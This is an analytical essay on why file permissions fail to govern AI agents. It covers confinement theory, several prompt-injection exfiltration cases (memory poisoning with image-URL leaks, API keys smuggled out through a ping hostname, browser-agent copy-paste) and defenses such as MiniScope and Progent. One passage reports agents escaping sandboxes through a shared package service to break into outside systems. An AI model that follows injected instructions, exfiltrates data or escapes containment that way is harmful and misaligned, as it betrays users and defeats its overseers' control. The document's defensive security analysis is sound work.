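# Whether file permissions are enough to govern what AI agents do with data

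## File permissions, AI agents and the question between them

File permissions are rules on files and folders that determine which users and programs may read, change or run them. Unix, Linux and Windows all have them, and organisations use them for everyday purposes such as keeping payroll records from staff who don't need to see them. This is called file-based access control.

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools (such as a file reader, a mail program or a web browser), see the results and choose its next step. People use agents for office work such as summarising documents, drafting replies and sending the results to clients. The agent has to open files to do this work, and it often uses the account of the person it works for, so it can open any file that person can. Once a file is open, its permissions no longer control what happens to its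 contents, and an agent can read, combine, rewrite and send those contents within a single task. Are file permissions enough to govern such a program, and if not, what should replace or supplement them?

### How a file permission works

*The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes a file permission scheme that Linux still largely follows. Every user has an identification number, and the system marks each file with the number of the user who created it, who becomes its owner. In the paper's 1978 revision, each file also has nine yes-or-no settings for reading, writing and executing by the owner, other members of the owner's group, and everybody else. A payroll department might set them so that it can change the salary sheet, a group of managers can read it, and nobody else has access. The settings apply to people, but programs open the files, and a program normally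 has the rights of whoever started it (security researchers call this ambient authority).

The nine settings can express only simple rules. If payroll wants to let one project lead from outside the managers' group see the sheet, it needs an access control list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines this as a list of the principals with authority to use an object, where a principal is any entity to which the system grants rights. Linux offers such lists for finer-grained control, according to its manual page *acl(5)*. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Interaction Between Threads and Securable Objects*, a running program has an access token that identifies its user, and a protected object has a list of entries that allow or deny particular rights. Windows checks the token against the list before it lets the program use the object.

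The system makes that comparison when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write, and this matters a good deal for agents. A Linux program that wants to read a file calls open() with the file's name. If the user has read permission, the system returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program presents with each later request to read (see the manual page *open(2)*). Windows returns a similar token, a handle, and "it's yours to keep", as Raymond Chen writes in Microsoft's *The security check happens at the acquisition of the handle* (2020). If an administrator makes a file read-only while a program holds a handle for writing, the program can go on writing. Chen defends the design on grounds of speed. Matching a user against a long list is slow, so the system does it once and records the result in the handle.

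Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and they advise scepticism towards designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Some network file systems do check again, so the server can refuse a read even after open() has succeeded. But even a check on every read can't control what a program does with bytes it has already read.

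A file's permissions do not automatically carry over when a program copies its data. When a program creates a file on Linux, the system makes the account running the program the file's owner and sets the permissions from the program's request and the defaults for that process or folder. The files the program read earlier do not affect either. So if the project lead runs a program that reads the salary sheet and saves the figures in a new file, she owns that file, and payroll's list of who may read the sheet does not apply to it.

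Security researchers have long known this. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. They also described a more ambitious control, "putting strings on information", which would still apply after the guard had let someone in. In their example, a client gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems had such controls in 1975, and the mechanisms were incomplete. Organisations managed anyway, largely because people supplied the missing control. A project lead who has seen the salary sheet knows not to paste it into a letter to another firm, and her employment contract gives her another reason not to.

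### What an agent does with a file

With an agent, a model makes many of the choices that the project lead used to make. Its work on a file goes roughly like this:

1. The user types a task. The software around the model places it in the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step.
2. The model produces a tool call, a request with arguments that the surrounding software carries out. Here the request is to read a file.
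3. The software opens the file, and the operating system checks the permission.
4. The software adds the file's text to the context, next to the user's task and the text of any other files.
5. The model generates new text from everything in the context. This may be a paragraph of a report, or another tool call.
6. The software carries out that call, which may send the new text to somebody by email, and adds the result to the context. The loop then returns to step 5 until the model produces a final answer.

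The permission check on the file ends at step 3, before use of the data begins at step 4. The file's contents are then text in a program's memory, with no owner or access list. If the model runs on another company's servers, step 4 also sends the text to those servers. By step 5 the contents may no longer be recognisable, since a model's summary of a document need not share a sentence with it. Removing the user from the file's access list at this stage only blocks later attempts to open the file, because the text is already in the model's context.

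In step 6, the mail service does check that the account may send mail, but neither that check nor the file permission check connects the email with the file. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent needs separate authorisation at each boundary that data crosses: one to read a record, another to disclose it to a hosted service, another to share a draft with a second agent, and another to release the result outside the organisation. File permissions cover only reading, and on Zhou and Zhang's account, permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

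Ordinary software has always had this freedom too, and few people worry about it. A mail program, for example, can attach any file that its user can open. But according to Zhou and Zhang, the programmer of a conventional system fixes the order of operations in advance and keeps that logic apart from untrusted data. Someone can therefore inspect a mail program and establish that it attaches files only when the user clicks a button. An agent works out its sequence of operations while it runs, from a context that mixes instructions with retrieved material.

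That mixture also makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in data an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with nothing at the source to separate them. Developers have tried marking the untrusted parts and training models to respect the marks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, analyses eleven attacks on real products and reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways round such defences. The paper predicts that defences inside the model will always fail against a determined attacker. It acknowledges that this is a conjecture, though the record so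 far favours it.

The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing the rules outside it. This is done by a reference monitor, trusted software that checks every protected action against the policy before the action happens. The monitor is useful only if all security-relevant actions must pass through it and nothing can bypass it. Operating systems already have a reference monitor for files, which checks permissions when a program opens one. Its weakness for governing agents is its policy, which can refer to users, files, reading and writing, but not to what a message contains or where its contents came from.

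### Mara's report

The following example, which builds on one in Zhou and Zhang, illustrates the gap. Mara runs a project that her firm shares with a partner firm. She asks an agent to write a status report from her project notes and a document from the partner, and to email it to Alice at the partner firm. The same folder holds a salary sheet, which payroll lets Mara read because she plans the project's budget. The partner's document includes a request to copy Bob on all status reports. Mara is allowed to read all three files and to email anyone.

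The agent might do what she wants, which is to use the notes and the partner's document and write to Alice alone. Or it might list the folder, mistake the salary sheet for useful background on costs, and tell Alice what the lead engineer earns. This could happen without an attacker if the agent misjudged what was relevant. The agent might also treat the line about Bob as part of its task and add him to the recipients. If it did both, Bob would receive the salary information too.

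File permissions allow all of these outcomes. Mara may read every file the agent opened, and every account that sent a message had the right to send it. A log of permission checks would therefore contain no refusals in any of these cases.

The disclosure of the salary figures is a failure of confidentiality, which concerns who may learn a piece of data. Payroll allowed Mara, but not Alice, to learn the figures. Its access list could not record that Alice must not learn them, because the list has an entry for reading but none for reading without passing the data on.

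Bob's case concerns integrity, meaning how far the source of a piece of data may be trusted to influence actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's older term, unauthorised modification, is narrower and covers only changes to stored information. None occurred here, because all three files are unchanged. The problem is that a document from outside the firm determined the recipient of Mara's mail. The result may also be a breach of confidentiality, if Bob should not see the report, but the cause is the document's influence on the agent.

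Perhaps the line is innocent and Bob is Alice's manager. The agent does not need to establish whether the line's author meant harm, which software is poorly placed to find out. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within what the user has authorised from information that would enlarge the authorisation. A trusted directory that gives Alice's address is the first kind, because Mara has already decided that Alice gets the report. The line proposing Bob is the second kind, because it would add a recipient. A document from the partner has no authority to do that, however reasonable the request, but the agent could ask Mara, who does.

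### Replace, refine or add

Zhou and Zhang offer a condition that makes the shortfall exact. Let P be the policy that the user has approved. Let M(P) be the credentials and enforcement rules that put it into practice, and E(M(P)) all the effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The controls preserve the policy if

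α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The condition is that the controls let through only what the policy permits. Mara's policy permits one report, from two sources, to one person. Her file permissions and her right to send mail also let through a message to Bob and a message with salaries in it, so the condition fails even if the agent behaves well. The condition doesn't require the controls to let through everything the policy permits, so a system that blocked all mail would satisfy it. Any alternative must therefore also be tested on how much of the wanted work still gets done.

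The question, then, is whether to replace file permissions with some other basis of control, to refine them, or to keep them at the door and add something behind it. The main candidates are these:

- Narrower permissions would give the agent, for each task, fewer files and tools than its user has, and in this case no salary sheet.
- Labels would mark each piece of data with its confidentiality, its integrity or both, and pass the marks on to whatever the agent derives from it, so that software can enforce rules on where the data may go (information-flow control).
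- A divided agent would keep restricted or untrusted text away from the planner, the part that chooses the next tool call, so that the line about Bob never reaches the component that picks recipients.
- Provenance checks would trace each value in a tool call to its sources and refuse an address that came out of the partner's document.
- Derivation rules, for data in databases, would state which records a query may combine and who may see the result.
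- Capabilities would give the agent unforgeable references, each of which names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways, so that it could hold one for mailing Alice and none for mailing Bob.

Of these, only capabilities could replace the access list entirely. Narrower permissions refine it, and the others add controls without changing it. They also address different parts of Mara's problem. Withholding the salary sheet protects the salaries but does nothing about Bob, because the agent has to read the partner's document and send mail to do its job.

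## How data leaks when every file permission is respected

The gap in Mara's case is older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program (a "service") on private data. Even if the customer's system blocks all unauthorised access, so that the service can read only what he gives it, the service can still harm him by producing wrong results or passing his data to its owner. Wrong results at least give him evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

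Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak a customer's data. If the service has a memory, it can collect the data and return it the next time its owner calls it. It can also write to a file in its owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner can read, or send a message to another program. It can encode a little information in its bill, in whether a file is open or closed, or in how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson sorted these into storage that other programs can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for passing information. A permission check on the customer's file prevents none of these leaks, because they happen after the service has read the file.

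Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. A program that also calls no other programs can't leak, but he thought banning such calls was quite impractical. Under a milder rule, it can call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", where the caller determines everything that goes into them. For example, the customer would work out the bill himself from a published price, and the service could accept or refuse the job.

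Agents fit these rules badly. Some keep memories between conversations, and many call tools that other companies run. Masking works for a bill but not for a status report, because Mara can't fix the wording beforehand if she wants the agent to write it. She could still fix the recipient. The source of the danger has changed too. Lampson worried about a service that leaked data to its owner. The company that makes Mara's agent may have no interest in her firm's salaries, and a leak may instead start with a stranger whose text the agent reads, or happen without anyone intending it.

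### Four ways for data to get out

Prompt injection is the best-documented way data leaks when every file permission is respected. It can lead the agent to fetch data it is allowed to access and send it elsewhere. The request to copy in Bob is a mild example.

An agent can also reveal confidential information by combining files that are harmless separately. Suppose Mara's notes give the project's wage bill as £31,000 in March and £38,500 in April, and a staff list that everyone at the firm may read shows that one engineer joined on 1 April and nobody left. Neither file contains a salary, but if the agent tells Alice that costs rose by £7,500 because of the new engineer, it has disclosed that engineer's monthly salary. Keeping the salary sheet from the agent would not have prevented this. None of the incidents described below took this form, perhaps because such a leak is hard to spot when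 all the files involved, and the sentence in the report, seem harmless.

Copies can lose the restrictions of the original, as happens with some output from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail, documents and chats. Organisations that use Microsoft's office software can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a document or an email, and set rules for everything that carries the label. They can also label a whole team's workspace, but according to Microsoft's documentation, chat messages that Copilot summarises from a team labelled Confidential don't display that label in Copilot Chat. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), citing Microsoft's release notes, reports that files generated by Copilot have automatically inherited the highest label in their source data only since the release of 1 July 2026, although drafts in Word had done so since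 early 2024. The gaps have narrowed since July, but some remain. An audio summary takes the strictest label of its sources when a user saves it to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, but for now has no label if it stays in a Copilot notebook, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

Someone who reads an unlabelled summary may be entitled to read the original, so a missing label is not itself a leak. But anyone who forwards the summary sees no warning, and software that checks for the label will not act on it. Microsoft warns in its guidance that when organisations build their own agents without explicit requirements, each development team decides what label a summary should carry, and the results will be inconsistent.

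Finally, data can leak by mistake. The agent may misjudge what belongs in a report, as with Mara's salary sheet, or the software around the model may fail to apply a rule its developers wrote.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the most systematic account of how these failures occur in practice. It examines eleven attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, DeepSeek and the coding agents Devin, Amp, Cursor and Claude Code, and identifies which of five established security principles each system violated. The paper's summary table and case descriptions don't quite agree, so this section gives counts for the table alone and for the table and descriptions together.

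| Principle | What it requires | Attacks, by the table | Attacks, by table and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 | 3 |
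| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | 2 |

The differences come from two cases. The text also lists least privilege for the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for the attack on Cursor. Neither difference affects the most striking result, that all eleven attacks violated secure information flow.

That figure depends partly on how broadly the paper applies the principle. Its definition concerns sensitive information getting out, which is a matter of confidentiality, but it marks an attack on Devin partly because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin, which is a matter of integrity. If only confidentiality counts, nine of the eleven descriptions fit, because they include data reaching an outsider, at least as a possible result. The other two describe an outsider's commands running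 on the user's machine. One is an attack on Amp, and the other is AI ClickFix, a trick that works on agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse.

The authors chose and sorted the attacks themselves. They call the attacks representative but give no rule for selecting them, and they don't report how many users lost data. For ten of the eleven attacks, the paper cites the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-authored an earlier, longer version of the analysis, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). The collection is good evidence that this kind of failure can occur in many products from different companies. It can't show how common such failures are outside a researcher's tests, or whether attacks or accidents cause more leaks.

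File permissions were relevant to three of the eleven cases. Amp could edit its own settings file, so an attacker could get Amp to add commands to the list that ran without approval. The paper suggests preventing the agent from changing that file, which an ordinary file permission can do. For Cursor, it suggests confining the agent to the folders it is working on, and for one of the two attacks on Devin, it suggests refusing access to files of secrets unless the task needs them. For the other eight cases, the paper proposes other kinds of defences, such as filtering the agent's output, limiting the servers it may contact, or asking the user for approval.

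### Where the data went in two of the cases

The attack on ChatGPT's memory affected the company's app for Apple's Mac computers. The app has a feature called Memories, which stores information about the user and makes it available in later conversations. The data took this path:

1. The user had the app read a document or web page that contained an outsider's instructions.
2. The app saved those instructions in Memories.
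3. In later conversations the saved instructions were part of the context, so the model followed them there too.
4. The app requested an invisible image from the outsider's server, and the address of the image included text from the conversation.

The app already had all the access the attack required. It was allowed to write to its own memory and fetch images from the web, and the user had willingly typed the conversation into it. The attack also continued after the conversation in which it began, which is the danger Lampson's rule against memory was meant to prevent.

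Two rules were missing. One would have kept text from an outside document out of Memories unless the user agreed, and the other would have stopped conversation text from going to a server the user had not chosen. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the fix was a check on which web addresses ChatGPT may contact, which implements part of the second rule. They also suggest cleaning whatever enters Memories or asking the user to confirm it, but they note that judging whether free text or a web page is safe often depends on another model, which can be wrong.

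Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. In this attack, the attacker hid instructions in a code file that led the agent to read a settings file containing API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services. The agent then ran *ping*, a common command for testing a network connection, and put the secret in the name of the machine to test. A computer has to look up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the secret to a server the attacker controlled.

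Claude Code already asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Its makers had mistakenly left *ping* off that list, so Claude Code didn't ask the developer. The operating system didn't block the command either, because the developer's account could read the settings file and run *ping*. A list of approved commands sorts them by their usual purpose, and *ping* is usually harmless. This use was harmful because the name came from a file of secrets. The missing rule was that nothing from that file may appear in a request that leaves the machine, whichever command makes it. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a slightly simpler rule, that such commands may contact only domains that are trusted or that the user has approved.

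### When there is no attacker

In January 2026 Microsoft's customers found that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, although their organisations had set a rule to exclude such emails from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributes the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

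Office365ITPros also shows how the rule should work. Its writer used a system that already had the fix, sent an email labelled Confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

Microsoft's statement to the press describes almost exactly how permissions can work while control over use fails. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that the company's access controls "remained intact". Users had written the affected emails themselves. Yet the spokesperson also said that Copilot should have excluded those emails. Both statements can be true because an access list controls whether a person may read an email, but doesn't control whether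 an assistant may process it.

The harm may have been slight. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that a confidential email reached the wrong person, and a user who reads a summary of her own draft learns nothing new. The risk was that a user might ask Copilot to write a letter to a client and send it without noticing that a sentence came from a confidential email.

A far more serious incident also had no outside attacker. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The agents went beyond their permissions when they entered these systems, but their escape began with access that OpenAI had given them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, each run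 was in its own sandbox (a restricted environment) and could not connect directly to the internet, but all the runs could use a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents exchanged messages through this service and had it make internet requests for them. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI had confined the agents but not a program they could call, and that program also gave them shared storage.

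### Are these only implementation bugs?

A defender of existing controls could reply that these are ordinary software failures. Developers overlooked *ping* in one case and left two mail folders out of a check in the other, and the companies fixed both. File permission systems have had bugs too, and nobody concludes that access lists are the wrong idea. The position paper argues similarly for the controls it prefers, saying that the OpenAI incident exposed incomplete implementations and did not prove that containment fails.

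One way to test the objection is to check whether each repair restored an existing rule or added a new one. By that test the Copilot error was a bug, because the product already had a rule covering the right emails and the code failed to apply it in two folders. The Claude Code case is also closer to a bug, since the product had a rule about risky commands and *ping* was missing from it by mistake. But that rule covered commands rather than the data in them, so even with a complete list, the developer would have had to judge from each command whether it contained anything private.

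The ChatGPT memory case fits the objection less well. The app saved a memory and loaded an image, as it was built to do, and the fix added a check on addresses. The attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its owner, fits even less well. A page on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, led the agent to an attacker's page. The agent then opened a settings page on another site where the user was already logged in, copied personal details, and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page. Such an agent is meant to follow links, copy and paste, so no single step was faulty. A rule to prevent the leak would have had to connect the pasting with the source of the text. The position paper rejects asking the user to confirm every move as a remedy, because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge.

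The recurrence of these flaws matters, but only a little. One of the eleven attacks stole private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 by hiding it in a link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that the security firm Varonis later found another flaw in the same product, SearchLeak, which let attackers take emails and authentication codes through crafted web addresses. Microsoft patched both flaws. But web browsers also need repeated repairs, and SearchLeak relied partly on conventional web security flaws.

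The repairs are better evidence, because each closes one exit while the data stays available to an agent that has others. This is true of taking *ping* off the list of free commands and of checking the addresses that ChatGPT contacts. For the 2024 Copilot attack, the position paper concedes that nobody can list all the safe web addresses, so a filter on links gives only an incomplete guarantee. Lampson met the same difficulty. His approach required the designer to find and block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

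The objection explains some of the incidents, which good engineering would have prevented, but not why the other products let private text leave through actions they permitted by design. A rival explanation, which requires no new kind of control, is that the agents had access to too much. An agent that had never opened the file of API keys could not have leaked them.

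## How far narrower permissions can go

Violations of least privilege were the second most common failure in the position paper's eleven attacks, so tighter permissions might have stopped or limited several of them. Tighter permissions also don't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons and however well it evades detection. The best argument against building a new model of control is that most agents have far more access than they need, and organisations should fix that first.

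### How much access agents have

Much of the evidence on access comes from surveys commissioned by security companies that sell remedies for the problem they report. 1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data they had not been approved to reach. Of the developers, 40% gave agents access that continues after the task ends. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too much access, which include ordinary automated services as well as agents.

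Delinea, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, also found in a survey that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some agents inherited all the permissions of the person who launched them, including rights that person had accumulated over years. The article gives no sample size, and the sample may not be representative, since 99.7% of the leaders reported having a formal policy on AI access to data.

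A third survey asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for their two main controls on AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* doesn't name the survey's sponsor, but the expert it quotes, Raghu Nandakumara, works for the security company Illumio. He thinks firms put off defining permissions because it is hard and nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent.

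Academic studies have examined the permissions themselves. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", reusable packages of instructions and code that agents load, and found that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, had more privilege than their tasks required. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connections to services such as Gmail with the minimum those connections needed. Six of the nine connections it lists requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, advertised only reading mail but also requested permission to change and delete it. The companies may have changed these settings since. The surveys and the academic studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared, but excess access is clearly common.

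### A separate identity and a temporary grant

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account. Mara's firm could create one and add it to the access lists for the project notes and the partner's document. Payroll's access list for the salary sheet would not include it, so the operating system would refuse to open the sheet for the agent but would still open it for Mara. This needs only the file permissions the firm already has. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement, in which each agent has a managed identity with roles limited to its work.

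Giving an agent its own account leaves open how much that account should be able to do. If several employees share an agent and its account has all the rights that any of them needs, Mara could use it to reach files she can't open herself. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, wants organisations to trust agents less than the people who use them. But in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he is sceptical of vendors who suggest that managing an agent's identity is enough. An agent with a verified identity may still have no good reason to see the data it requests.

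Nor does an account say when access should end. Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, ties permissions to a session of work. It builds on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one online service act on their account at another without handing over a password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which permits a set of operations (methods), such as reading calendar events. MiniScope works as follows:

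1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking account of those the user has already granted.
3. MiniScope asks the user to approve any new scopes for one operation, for the session or permanently.
4. The agent receives a session token, while MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credentials only if the call passes.
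6. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the permissions that the user granted for that session.

Step 2 is harder than it sounds, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods have more than one route to permission. The solver therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

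on condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. By default, a scope's cost depends on the number of methods it allows.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. Commercial language models given the same job of choosing scopes found the best set in only 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. The burden on users was larger. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm permissions at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

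The solver's measure of "smallest" also fits privacy imperfectly, because it counts methods regardless of how much data is involved or how sensitive it is. In the hierarchy that MiniScope builds for Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events ranks as broader than the general scope for reading events, because it permits more methods. Someone worried about confidentiality would rank them the other way. Developers can substitute another measure, but they then have to decide how many harmless methods should count as much as one sensitive file. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

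The larger limit is that MiniScope gives no protection within a scope once the user has granted it. An OAuth permission to send mail doesn't normally specify a recipient, so Mara's agent could still email Bob.

### Permissions on resources and on arguments

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data that a call would reach. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developers uses the call's arguments to work out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has and allows the call only if nothing remains. For agents that use a browser, it hides the parts of the page they aren't permitted to see.

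In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration, an agent with permission to read June calendar events could not read July's or add an event in June. It could book a flight only after the user granted permission for that flight, and a further request for the user's credit card details failed. These are worked examples, and they report no rates of attack or task completion. They consider the system's main practical weakness to be the need to maintain its functions and page descriptions, since an error in these can expose data or block legitimate work.

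AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them. A user might let an agent edit one event on a certain day, and the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes more generally between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole period of work. An agent can stay within its permissions on every call and still keep those permissions longer than it needs them.

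A third approach writes rules for tool calls and their arguments. Popular tools for building agents don't do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three of them, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that they control which tools an agent is offered but leave out authorisation of each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, add that check. For Mara's task, a Progent policy could contain two rules:

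- Allow the file-reading tool if the file is the project notes or the partner's document.
- Allow the email tool if the only recipient is Alice.

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the agent can't open the salary sheet or write to Bob, even if the partner's document leads it to try. Rules on arguments greatly extend what narrower permissions can control because they cover recipients as well as files.

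Progent uses a language model to write the rules. The model writes the initial policy from only the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Progent treats as trustworthy. As the agent gathers more information, the model may propose changes. A separate logical solver then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, it is a narrowing and takes effect at once. An injected instruction might fool the model into proposing permission to email Bob, but the solver would classify this as an expansion.

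Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks unaided, and Progent reduced the share that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse on security and usefulness, which supports checking the arguments in tool calls.

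The main tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing, and the protection came from the model's skill at writing rules. The initial rules alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed review. The AgentDojo tests also let the agent use non-sensitive reading tools freely, so they are stronger evidence that Progent can restrict what an agent does than that it can restrict what an agent reads.

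*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make errors when they write such policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver is careful. Narrower permissions can also block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging such systems by false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. Progent, MiniScope and AC4A have different kinds of evidence behind them, so nobody can yet rank them.

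### Least privilege begins with the plan

All these systems must determine what the task requires, and that depends on how the agent does it. Suppose Mara's agent submits a plan to read everything in the project folder and then write the report. A solver that computes the plan's minimum permissions would include access to the salary sheet, because the plan involves reading it, even though Mara's task doesn't require it.

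Zhou and Zhang draw the conclusion that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses its plan. Let g be the goal and Π_q(g) the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q. A plan π needs permissions A(π), and the user has granted permissions G. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

The agent should look for a good enough plan that stays within the permissions it already has. Mara's grant covers the notes, the partner's document and mail to Alice, so a plan that uses only these qualifies, while the plan to read the whole folder does not. If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access, disclosure and cost each involves and the effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask Mara what she wants.

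The argument strengthens the case for narrower permissions, since some access seems necessary only because of how agents usually plan. It is hard to apply, though, because someone must judge whether a plan will produce a good enough report before the agent carries it out, and the agent may have to look at some files to find out which ones matter. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and treating anything further as a separate request. Mara's agent might start with the file names, which would probably be enough to rule out the salary sheet.

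Some plans are also hard to compare. One might read a sensitive file on Mara's own computer, while another avoids that file but sends less sensitive records to an outside analysis service. Which is less intrusive depends on the firm's policy, and Zhou and Zhang want the system to present such trade-offs openly.

### When the task needs the salaries

In a different version of the task, the partner firm pays half the project's labour costs, and Alice needs the total so far, which Mara has to work out from the salary sheet. Payroll could put the total in a separate file so that the agent would not need the sheet. That is often the best solution, although a total can itself reveal one person's pay, as in the new engineer's case. Otherwise, the agent needs permission to read the salary sheet and to send mail to Alice. Those two permissions allow the report Mara wants, but also an email listing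 everyone's salary.

More detailed permissions don't help if the system still checks each call separately against a fixed list. If the list includes reading the salary sheet and sending Alice a particular message, the agent can read the sheet and then send the message. The system can prevent that sequence only by removing one of the two calls from the list, and then the agent can't make that call for any purpose. A list of separate permissions can't express the rule that the salaries must not reach Alice, because that rule describes a relation between the calls.

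Progent's conditions can match patterns in an argument, so a rule could restrict the text of m, for example by blocking any message that contains a figure from the sheet. But "£7,500" might be an engineer's monthly pay or a supplier's invoice, and the pattern would match both. The agent could also get past the rule by rounding the figure, writing it in words or telling Alice that one engineer earns twice as much as another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the least privilege the task requires. Sharma and Grossman give an example that involves only reading, in which an agent with permission to see this week's calendar can infer next week's meetings from events marked "weekly".

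### Rules that depend on history

A reference monitor can do more if it remembers earlier calls. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the policies that a system can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs, and used automata to specify them. An automaton here is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Two states are enough for the salary sheet:

- In the first state, the agent has not read the sheet and may send mail to Alice.
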